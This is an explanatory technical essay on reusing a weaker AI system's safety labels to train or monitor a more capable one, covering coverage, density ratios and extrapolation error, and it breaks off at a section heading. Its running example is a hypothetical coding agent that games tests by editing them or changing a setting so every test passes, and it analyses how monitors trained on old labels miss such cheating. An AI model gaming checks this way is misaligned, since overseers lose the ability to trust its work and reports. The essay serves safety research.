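# Safety labels from weaker AI systems: how well they cover a more capable one

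## What does it mean to reuse a weaker system's safety labels?

A safety label records a person's or model's judgment of something an AI system did, either whether it was harmful or how it compared with an alternative. Developers use these labels to train systems to do less of what the labellers objected to. They also use them to train monitors, which are separate models that read a system's output and flag or block what looks dangerous. Collecting labels is slow and expensive, so developers tend to keep using them after a more capable system has replaced the one the labels describe.

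Two problems can then arise, which are easy to confuse, though either can occur without the other. The newer system may do things the older one never did, so no labels exist for them. The existing labels may also be wrong, because whoever made them could not tell a harmful action from a harmless one.

Reusing a weaker system's safety labels is common. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) published 333,963 safe-or-unsafe annotations of answers that Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, gave to provocative questions. Its follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 265,000 question-answer pairs from three Alpaca models of seven or eight billion parameters, and left out larger models partly because of the computing required. The paper then used judges (learned models that score behaviour) trained on these answers to score models from other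 families, including Gemma and Qwen1.5, and reported close agreement with human raters. New monitors also use old labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a safety classifier trained on WildGuardTrain, a set of human-annotated prompts and responses from 2024.

### Policies, actions and records

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that takes an action at each step, such as a keystroke, and then receives an observation. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on all its past actions and observations. A language model's action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word), a whole answer, or a command that the model runs on a computer.

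Reuse involves two policies. The behaviour policy is the system whose recorded actions were labelled, here the weaker one. The target policy is the system that developers now want to train or monitor with those labels, here the more capable one. Neither has to do the labelling. For BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B generated the responses and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled them. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), another public safety dataset, three language models decided by majority vote whether a response was safe.

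Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It can fix the code, report failure, edit the test, or change a setting so that every test passes whatever the code does. These are invented probabilities for a weaker and a stronger system:

| Action | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Report failure | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Edit the test | 0.199 | 0.10 |
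| Change the setting | 0.001 | 0.20 |

The weaker system changes the setting once in 1,000 attempts on average, so more than a third of recorded sets of 1,000 attempts would contain no case. The stronger system does it about 200 times in 1,000, a density ratio (the target policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's) of about 200. A monitor that had learned only to recognise edited tests would show cheating falling by about half, from 0.199 to 0.10, when the true rate had risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

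A developer can use the weaker system's labels to make the stronger one safer in two ways. One is to train a reward model on the labels to predict the score a labeller would give, then train the stronger system to score well on it. The other is to train a classifier on the labels and use it to monitor the stronger system's output. Either model returns a number for every action it is given, including a settings change with one example or none in its training data.

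Leike and colleagues say that one advantage of reward modelling is that developers can plug in a more capable agent. In their scheme, however, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, and so has a chance to see and mark down any new behaviour. A developer who relies on a finished set of labels can still plug in a more capable agent, but loses the continuing feedback that dealt with new behaviour.

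### Three kinds of label

The simplest label marks an action as safe or unsafe. For example, editing the test would be labeled unsafe, and fixing the code would be labeled safe. In BeaverTails, annotators could label an answer safe only if they found no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

A second kind of label records whether harm followed. For example, somebody notes that broken code reached customers after the agent edited the test. The closest formal counterpart is the dataset that *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from. It is a fixed list of entries, each with a situation, the action taken, the situation that came next and the reward. Such a record is attractive where actions are hard to judge, because nobody has to judge the action itself. But it covers only what happened when this particular system acted.

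The third kind is a preference between two responses. Trainers commonly fit a reward model r to preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted preference between two actions depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so preferences alone can rank actions but can't determine which scores count as safe. A labeller who prefers editing the test to changing the setting has not necessarily judged either action safe. Ji, Hong and colleagues solved this by training their model of harm on both preferences and verdicts, so that a score of zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful.

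Some kinds of label are also noisier than others. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed with one another 81.68% of the time on verdicts, but 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

Sorting labelled data by who took each action and who labelled it separates the two problems. A labeller is "strong" if it can judge those actions correctly.

| | Weak labeller | Strong labeller |
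|---|---|---|
| **Weaker system acted** | No labels for the stronger system's new actions; some existing labels wrong | No labels for the new actions; existing labels right |
| **Stronger system acted** | Labels for the new actions, some of them wrong | Neither problem |

Wrong labels and missing examples need separate remedies. If an expert reread the weaker coding agent's 1,000 attempts and corrected every label, the data would still contain only about one example of a changed setting. Recording the stronger agent instead would supply 200 examples. But a labeller that sees only that all the tests passed would label those 200 "safe", and recording ten times as many attempts would produce 2,000 wrong labels.

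Offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record with no further trials, belongs in the upper right cell. Researchers in this field generally take the recorded rewards as correct. According to Levine and colleagues, the problem is hard because the algorithm has to estimate what would happen under courses of action the data do not show.

They illustrate the danger with a case in which every label is perfect. A learner is given the best action for each recorded situation and trains until it errs with probability ε on situations like those. The best available bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. This is because one mistake can put the learner in a situation unlike any in the record, where the error rate ε no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the labeller can also label situations the learner itself reaches,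 the bound grows only as Hε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the H²ε term is 10 mistakes and the Hε term is 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, and a real system may do much better, but improving the recorded labels would not close the gap because they are already correct.

Standard weak-to-strong experiments come closest to the lower left cell. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weak model's flawed labels. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained a small model on the true labels of the first half, and had it label the second. They then trained a large model on those labels and tested it on further examples from the same dataset. For chess, they trained the weak model on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the strong model, and held back 5,000 for the test.

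These experiments fit the table only loosely, because their inputs are ready-made questions, puzzles and pairs of replies, and no system acts. The weak labels cover the same sort of input as the test, so only their correctness is in doubt. The strong models nearly always did better than their labellers. The usual measure is performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak labeller and a strong model trained on correct labels that this training closes. These results are encouraging about wrong labels, but they are hardly any evidence about missing ones. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that most weak-to-strong evaluations still use matched or nearly matched training and test data. They found that reward models that did well on their own dataset could do badly on another one about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness.

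### The same vocabulary, a different reach

An action that a weaker language model "never" takes is usually still possible. If the model shares a vocabulary with a stronger one, it could in principle produce any text the stronger one writes, because each token normally has some probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *The Invisible Leash*, but add that many texts are so improbable as to be "effectively invisible under finite sampling". A text with probability s per attempt will probably not appear in n attempts if s is far below 1/n.

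As tasks get longer, s falls very fast. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this the task length at which the probability of success falls to one half, about ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A labeller looking at single steps would struggle to tell these two systems apart, but on a 1,000-step task the better one succeeds more than a third of the time and the other about once in 23,000 attempts.

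The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself, so Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gap between large and small widened as the task went on. Accuracy per step also fell once a model's own mistakes had accumulated in its context, so the formula overestimates weak models. Models that reason before answering did not show this decline, and the best of them, GPT-5, completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

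If a harmful plan has many steps, the weaker system's record may therefore contain only attempts that the system abandoned early. Each attempt may be correctly labeled "safe", but no label covers the whole plan.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that this horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, labels two years old describe systems with about a tenth of the current time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

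The distance is smaller when the stronger system is the weaker one after further training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. Under one training method, where the two versions diverged strongly, the original gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of the trained model's first-choice tokens. Wu and colleagues found something similar for whole answers. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the original 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across their tests, one trained model solved 48 questions that its original never solved, but could no longer solve 175 that the original could.

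In such a case, a developer could get labels for much of the stronger system's behaviour by sampling the weaker one many times. This takes little compute and is probably underused. But these comparisons involved models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly answering self-contained questions. For the two hypothetical systems on the 1,000-step task, the same approach would take about 23,000 full-length attempts, on average, to produce one example to label.

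## How can the gap in coverage be measured?

Counting attempts works for one action at a time. To judge a whole record, a safety team has to compare the two systems' probabilities across everything the stronger one does. Statisticians have several standard measures for this. In these measures, q(a|s) is the probability that the weaker system takes action a in situation s, and p(a|s) is the same probability for the stronger system. Because the measures depend only on p and q, they can reveal missing labels but not wrong ones.

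### Support

A system's support is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. The weaker system covers the stronger one in the loosest sense if

q(a|s) > 0 wherever p(a|s) > 0.

Where this condition fails, no amount of old data can show on its own whether an action is safe. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a paper on choosing between candidate language models, proves this with a small example in which the recorded system and the candidate never take the same action. The records would be identical whether the candidate scored −1 or +1, so nobody can use them alone to guarantee more than the lowest possible score.

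A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but zeros arise more easily with agents. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of ways to compare processes through the sequences they generate, point to prompts and tool states that never appear in an agent's logs. If the weaker coding agent had no permission to change settings and its successor does, the weaker agent's probability of that action, q, is exactly zero. One such step leaves the ratio of the two agents' probabilities undefined for the whole run.

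### Ratios and the worst case

For actions that both systems can take, the density ratio is w(a|s) = p(a|s)/q(a|s). These are the values for the coding agents, with a last column that the later measures need:

| Action | Weaker, q | Stronger, p | Ratio, w | q × w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Report failure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Edit the test | 0.199 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
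| Change the setting | 0.001 | 0.20 | 200 | 40.00 |

The ratio w is the weight a safety team should give each example from the weaker system when estimating something about the stronger one. For any quantity g, such as harm, the average of g under the stronger system equals the average of w × g under the weaker one.

A record of 1,000 attempts contains, on average, 199 edited tests, which count for about half an example each, and one changed setting, which counts for 200. The estimated rate of cheating is then (100 + 200)/1,000 = 0.30, which is correct. But the number of changed settings varies between records. There are none in 37% of records, which gives an estimate of about 0.10. Another 37% have exactly one, and the estimate is about right. In the 18% that have two, it is about 0.50. The method is therefore right on average, but its estimate is far off in nearly two-thirds of records.

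The worst-case coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max w(a|s), over all situations and actions.

Here C = 200. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which compares offline and online preference training, uses a stricter version that takes the largest ratio over every policy the target might be. A system that always changed the setting would have a ratio of 1/0.001, so the coefficient under that definition is 1,000.

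A safety team can use C to calculate an upper limit on how much worse a known weakness could get. If a monitor wrongly passes a type of action that makes up a share κ of the weaker system's output, that type makes up at most C × κ of the stronger system's. With κ = 0.001 and C = 200, the limit is 20%, and the example reaches this limit if the changed setting is the monitor's only blind spot. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) has a related theorem about learned safety filters. It separates "contamination", the unsafe output that a filter lets through, from "amplification", the increase in that output when a system then selects for high reward. Good coverage limits amplification but does not remove contamination, which comes from the filter's own mistakes.

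Developers often penalise a model in training for moving away from an earlier version, but the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can stay small even when C is large. The divergence is the average of ln w under the new model, and is about 0.99 for the two coding agents. An action whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred has a ratio of ten million, but adds only about 0.16 to the divergence. Song and colleagues make the same point in general form, so for online training they must separately assume that the ratios stay reasonable within a given KL distance.

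### How many examples is the record worth?

The chi-square divergence comes from the last column of the table. Its total is the mean squared ratio under the weaker system, and

χ² = (sum of q × w²) − 1.

The total is 40.8, so χ² is 39.8. One action that the weaker system hardly ever takes contributes 40 of that total. When χ² is large, reweighted averages will swing widely from one record to the next, as the cheating estimate did.

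Effective sample size turns this into a number of examples:

n_eff = n/(1 + χ²).

For estimating averages under the stronger system, 1,000 labelled attempts by the weaker agent are about as useful as 25 (1,000/40.8) by the stronger agent itself.

In practice, people usually compute effective sample size from the recorded weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². This can fail badly when the record happens to contain no changed setting, which is the kind of gap it should reveal. The formula then gives about 800 instead of 25, because the weight that would have lowered it is missing. The weights also average 0.8 when they should average 1, which is a clue that something is missing. Running the new system a few times is a better safeguard, since twenty attempts by the stronger agent would include a changed setting about 99% of the time.

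### What length does to the ratios

Over a run of several steps, the ratio for the whole run is the product of the ratios at each step. If the steps are independent and alike, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues show that the mean squared ratio is also a product:

1 + χ²(T steps) = (1 + χ²(one step))^T.

Suppose the two systems differ only mildly, with a mean squared ratio of 1.05 per step. Where the weaker system picks each of two options half the time, the stronger one would pick its favourite 61% of the time. After 200 steps the mean squared ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, so a team would need about 17,000 recorded runs to have the equivalent of one run by the stronger system.

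That figure probably overstates the gap for ordinary text. Steps aren't independent, and the preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a sentence, so two models will often agree on them. The 200 steps are better understood as 200 real choices on which the systems differ. The mean also depends heavily on rare runs with very large ratios. In this example, the stronger system's median run has a ratio of about 130, which is still poor coverage but far below 17,000.

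Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that extreme ratios can't dominate. Their coverage profile, in the notation used here, is

Cov_N = the probability, when the stronger system acts, that p/q is at least N.

A low Cov_N means good coverage. For the coding agents, Cov_N is 20% for any N from just above 1.2 up to 200, and zero beyond that. For the 200-step runs, Cov_1000 is about 27%.

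N is roughly the number of attempts the weaker system needs to match one attempt by the stronger one. In 200 attempts, the weaker agent has an 18% chance of changing the setting at least once, close to the stronger agent's 20% chance in a single attempt. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scorer keeps the best. They show that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for that method to work.

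The paper is mainly about pretraining, so in its theorems p is the source of the training text and q is the model that learns from it. One result bounds the profile using the KL divergence: Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e). For the coding agents at N = 200, the bound is 0.23 and the true value is 0.20. The bound becomes useless for long sequences, because the divergence of a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length. The central theorem shows that a model trained to predict the next token can achieve good coverage even when its divergence is large, with no explicit penalty for length.

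In transformers trained to find paths through graphs, the final divergence grew linearly with path length, while coverage stayed about the same. In another run, divergence kept improving during training as coverage got worse. For large N, coverage was also a better predictor than divergence of whether at least one of N answers would be right.

The theorem applies to a model trained on samples from the distribution it has to cover, and assumes that the model's class can represent that distribution exactly. A weaker system isn't trained on the behaviour of a successor that doesn't exist yet, so the theorem isn't evidence that old safety labels cope well with long tasks. The definition of coverage still applies. It is easier to use here than in pretraining, where nobody knows the true probability of a piece of text, because a developer can compute the probabilities that both language models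 assign.

### Does a judge need the exact sequence?

A good reply to these calculations is that a learned judge responds to features of its input instead of looking up each sequence in a table. Two runs can share the relevant features without sharing a sentence. If the judge has learned to recognise tampering, it can recognise it in the stronger system's runs even when the wording is different.

If editing the test and changing the setting count as one action, "interfere with the checks", the weaker agent takes it with probability 0.20 and the stronger with probability 0.30, a ratio of 1.5. The mean squared ratio falls from 40.8 to 1.20, and the effective sample size of the same 1,000 attempts rises from about 25 to about 830. Merging actions can never raise the mean squared ratio, so sequence ratios can overstate the problem, sometimes greatly.

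Chen, Huang and colleagues accept a form of this objection. For reasoning tasks, they suggest comparing only the probabilities of final answers, ignoring the reasoning that led to them, and they note that this never makes coverage look worse. They leave "semantic" coverage, which would account for a model's internal representations, to future work.

It is hard to know which actions the judge has merged. On a typical record, a judge that has learned "interferes with the checks" and one that has learned "modifies a test file" would agree on every example except the single changed setting. Their scores on the old data would therefore hardly differ, even though the first is worth trusting on the stronger system and the second is nearly useless there. Merging also assumes that the merged actions deserve the same label. That is reasonable if the label marks cheating, but less so if it measures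 harm, since an edited test hides one bug and the changed setting hides all of them.

The figure of 25 is pessimistic, and the figure of 830 depends on a guess about what the judge learned. Researchers use the term "coverage expansion" for a model generalising correctly to inputs that had no label. Coverage ratios show how much depends on this expansion, but they can't predict whether it will happen.

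### Coverage can collapse during training

The comparison so far has treated both systems as fixed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, a November paper whose authors include several from *The Coverage Principle*, study how coverage changes while a model learns from rewards. They measure how readily a model π produces a best answer, meaning one with the highest reward:

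C_π = the average over prompts of 1/π(best answers | prompt).

This is the expected number of attempts before a best answer appears, so a low value is again good. Suppose training went ideally, and the final model gave only best answers, in the same proportions as the starting model did. The mean squared ratio between the two models would then equal the starting model's C_π. If that were 6, a thousand labelled answers from the starting model would still count as about 167.

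Training can temporarily make the best answer much rarer. Huang and colleagues show this for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm on which many current training methods build, using a constructed case with one prompt and a starting model whose C_π is at most 6. REINFORCE strengthens each answer partly in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a common and fairly good answer can crowd out a rarer, better one. In their case, the average reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare for a time. C_π reaches the order of exp(1/√ε), up to constants in the exponent, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the maximum reward. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover, even with perfect gradients.

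A KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak to let the model approach the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only when the best answer has almost disappeared. The paper addresses this by periodically resetting the reference to the model's most recent version. The penalty can then be strong, and each round makes a small, safe improvement. If each round is accurate enough, then for most prompts every intermediate model gives best answers at least half as often as the starting model did.

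This is a worst-case theorem about a very simple policy. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to occur in practice too, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. It does show that neither a rising reward nor a KL penalty guarantees that a model still does what it used to do. A record taken late in training may therefore lack behaviour that an earlier checkpoint often showed, which is a reason to label several checkpoints. After the reference is reset, a small divergence from it no longer means a small divergence from the model whose answers people labelled.

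### Have these ratios been published for safety data?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published density ratios, or effective sample sizes derived from them, between a weaker and a more capable language model on safety data. Such measurements exist between language models on ordinary prompts, and one closely related measurement exists on harmful requests.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five configurations of language models on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They tried to evaluate each configuration by reweighting answers logged from one of them. The raw effective sample size could fall below 1% of the logged answers. Even for a clone of the logged configuration it was 26%, when it should have been 100%. This means the probabilities computed for the reweighting were unreliable, so part of any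 gap measured this way may be an artefact.

Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Scoring fresh answers with a calibrated judge got 94% right. The estimates stayed poor because smoothing can even out the weights but can't add answers that the logged system never gave. For configurations that differed, only 19–49% of logged answers fell in the region that contains 90% of the target configuration's answers. They recommend that this share be at least 70% before anyone relies on logs alone.

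Such a gap can appear even when the new system has no new abilities. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports effective sample sizes for a record of 3,973 school mathematics problems, where the target was the same model with best-of-N selection added. The effective sample size was the full 3,973 at N = 1, about 25 at N = 256, and about 10 at N = 512.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often safety-trained models comply with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Compliance is often too rare to see in a few answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To estimate compliance with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each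 model by altering its internal activations. They sampled answers from that version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

Reweighting worked here partly because of the direction of the comparison. The unsafe version produces far more of the rare behaviour than the model under study, so each harmful example gets a small weight. The unsafe version was also tuned to stay close to the original, because stronger steering made the estimates noisier. Reusing a weaker system's labels usually goes in the opposite direction, from a system that rarely does the dangerous thing to one that does it more often. For the coding agents, 1,000 attempts by the stronger agent would be worth about 580 for estimating the weaker agent's averages,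 but 1,000 attempts by the weaker agent would be worth only 25 for estimating the stronger agent's.

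## Why do value estimates fail on actions the data lack?

A coverage ratio shows where examples are scarce, but not what a model trained on them will predict there. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied such predictions using critics, which are models that predict the reward or harm that will follow an action. A critic's predictions can be badly wrong for actions the data lack, and an agent that chooses actions by predicted value tends to pick those whose value the critic overestimates.

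### Learning values from a fixed record

Q-learning is a standard way to train a critic. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

For each entry in the record (situation s, action a, reward r and next situation s′), the algorithm does the following:

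1. It asks the current critic for the value of every possible action a′ in s′.
2. It takes the highest of these values and computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
3. It adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves towards y.

The algorithm then goes through the record many more times. The problem starts in the first step, where the algorithm takes s, a, r and s′ from the record but chooses a′ itself, and perhaps nobody ever tried that action in s′.

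Suppose an entry shows that the weaker coding agent ran the tests, received no reward yet, and found one test failing. The critic's estimates are 0.8 for fixing the code, 0.3 for reporting the failure and −0.5 for editing the test, all about right. The agent never changes a setting in this record, and the critic's estimate for that action happens to be 1.4, when the true value is −1. The target for running the tests is then 0.99 × 1.4 = 1.39, when it should be 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79. The value of running the tests is now wrong too, even though the record covers that action very well because the agent ran them in nearly every attempt.

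Using the critic's own estimates in its targets is called bootstrapping. An agent still collecting data would soon change the setting, receive a bad reward and correct the estimate. An agent learning from a fixed record can't make this correction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains the problem by saying that the maximum selects an optimistic error and bootstrapping spreads it.

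### Three causes

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes, none of which requires a wrong label.

The simplest reason is missing data. If the data contain nothing similar to an action in a given situation, the value estimate for that action can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias arises when the same action can have different results, because the algorithm learns how likely each result is from the record alone. If changing the setting breaks the product one time in ten, but the record has only one case of the change and nothing broke, the critic will learn that the action is harmless.

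Training mismatch can occur even with plenty of data. Training minimises the average error over the record, so each action affects the result in proportion to how often the recorded system took it. A large error about the value of changing the setting would barely affect training on the weaker coding agent's record, even though the stronger agent changes the setting often. Reweighting the entries by density ratio can help, but only for actions the record contains.

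### Two agents, one set of data

Fujimoto and his co-authors tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic together with an actor, a second network that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second one learned from that data without taking any actions of its own during training.

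| Experiment | Data | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first agent did in 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety | Did worse than the first agent; its value estimates were highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The first agent's experience, with less noise, while both agents trained on it at the same time | Did much worse in every trial; its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable |
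| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained agent | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn |

The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data. But they started with different policies, so they made different mistakes. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result went into the shared data and corrected the mistake. When the second agent overrated some other action, neither agent tried it, which left many of the second agent's mistakes uncorrected.

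Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and generally found the same gap. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions highest in over 75% of situations on average. In another version, the researchers copied a well-trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the data the original went on to generate. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse. The original seldom took actions it rated poorly, so its data contained little to keep the copy's estimates of those actions accurate.

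The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the training data came from the second agent's own experience, and it disappeared at 50%. If safety labels behave at all similarly, a developer with many old labels could gain a good deal by adding a modest number from the new system.

Variety in the old data helps too. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on 10 million steps from one partly trained Atari agent (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). The algorithms generally did worse than that agent. Earlier work had reported good results from similar algorithms trained on an agent's whole training history, which came from many successive policies but was also five times as large.

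### How choosing the maximum creates optimism

A critic could underrate unfamiliar actions as often as it overrates them, but choosing the highest estimate would still create a bias towards optimism. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by 1.54 on average. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the formula for this average error, which is 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred.

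The highest value estimate can be too high even when the estimates' errors aren't independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

Missing data worsen this by making some errors much larger than others. Suppose the data cover nine of the ten actions well, so the critic's estimates for them each have a standard error of 0.1, but don't include the tenth, whose estimate has a standard error of 1. The tenth action then has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and in those cases its estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average.

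*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows the same thing with continuous actions, such as how hard a robot pushes with each joint. Recorded actions averaged around 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated values were nearly always at the edge of the permitted range. Layer normalisation, a common way to keep a network's outputs under control, did not prevent this.

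Van Hasselt and his co-authors reduced the overestimation by using one critic to choose the action and another to estimate its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this is only a partial remedy. The passive agents in the Atari experiments already used it and still failed.

### How errors build up

Bootstrapping then adds these errors together. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, show that the error after each update is at most the new error from that update plus γ times the worst expected error left by the previous one. If every update adds an error of e, the total can grow to

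e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this is 100e, so an error of 0.1 per update can grow to at most 10. The total can be smaller because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Choosing the maximum reduces this cancellation because it keeps selecting errors in the same direction. In the Hopper experiments, some estimates diverged. A constant e could not cause this, so the error per update must have been growing.

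More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because nothing in training directly reduces the error on actions missing from the data. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data for another simulated robot. Its critic predicted very large positive returns while the actual returns were negative, and adding expert data did not correct the overestimate.

More recent work shows that errors can build up even when the data lack nothing important. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four long simulated robot tasks, taking care to cover what a good policy would need. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest.

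One experiment isolated the cause with a simple task like a combination lock, where the agent must choose correctly hundreds or thousands of times in a row. The data covered every choice evenly. One critic used its own estimate after every step, while another added up 64 recorded rewards before using its estimate. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the first critic's estimates were much further from the true values. Gaps in the data are therefore only one source of e, and a critic with good coverage can still fail on a long task.

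Shortening the horizon means bootstrapping less often, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that it can also remove information needed to identify the best policy.

### Staying within the data

When a problem is small enough for the critic to be a table with one entry per situation and action, there is an exact equation for extrapolation error. Let P(s′|s,a) be the true probability that s′ follows, P_B(s′|s,a) the frequency in the record, and V_B(s′) the value of s′ as learned from the record. Fujimoto and his co-authors define the error ε as the true value minus the learned one, and show that

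ε(s,a) = Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P_B(s′|s,a)] × [r + γV_B(s′)] + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) × ε̄(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next situations and ε̄(s′) is the average error there under the policy in question. The first sum is new error, which arises where the record gives the wrong frequencies. The second is error carried back from later situations.

If the frequencies are right everywhere the policy goes, the first sum is zero at every step, so no error carries back. In a deterministic problem, where each action has only one possible result, a single example is enough to get the frequency exactly right, so a policy that takes only recorded actions has no extrapolation error. When results are random, removing the error completely could take infinitely many examples.

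Batch-constrained Q-learning applies this result by taking the maximum only over actions recorded in s′. If the problem is deterministic and the record consists of complete runs, the method finds the best policy that takes only actions recorded for each situation. From any recorded situation, this policy does at least as well as the system that produced the data.

Larger problems rarely repeat a situation exactly, so the practical version, BCQ, trains a model to generate actions like the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In all the original tests, including the three Hopper experiments, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data.

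The later Atari version uses a simpler rule, which allows an action only if its estimated probability under the recorded policy is more than 0.3 times that of the most likely action. For the weaker coding agent, the cut-off would be 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. The rule would exclude changing the setting (0.001) but allow editing the test (0.199), which the record's labels could then mark as unsafe. It would also exclude an excellent fix that the weaker agent hardly ever found. On most of the nine Atari games, this version performed only as well as the recorded agent did with its random noise removed, which falls short for a developer who wants the new system to be more capable. Conservative Q-learning, a later method, lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions instead of forbidding them.

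Another option is to penalise distance from the recorded actions. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied the strength of such a penalty on nine simulated movement tasks. They measured how many combinations of task and setting had an average score below 20, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The share was 0% under a strong penalty, 28% under a moderate one and 67% under a weak one. When they divided the same total change in the policy into four smaller steps, each tied to the policy from the step before, the share fell to 0% for the moderate penalty and 38% for the weak one.

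Moving the anchor may not have caused the improvement, because tying the later steps to the first policy instead worked about as well on average. The gain may come from the smaller first step, which keeps the actions in the critic's targets closer to the data.

### From predicted reward to predicted harm

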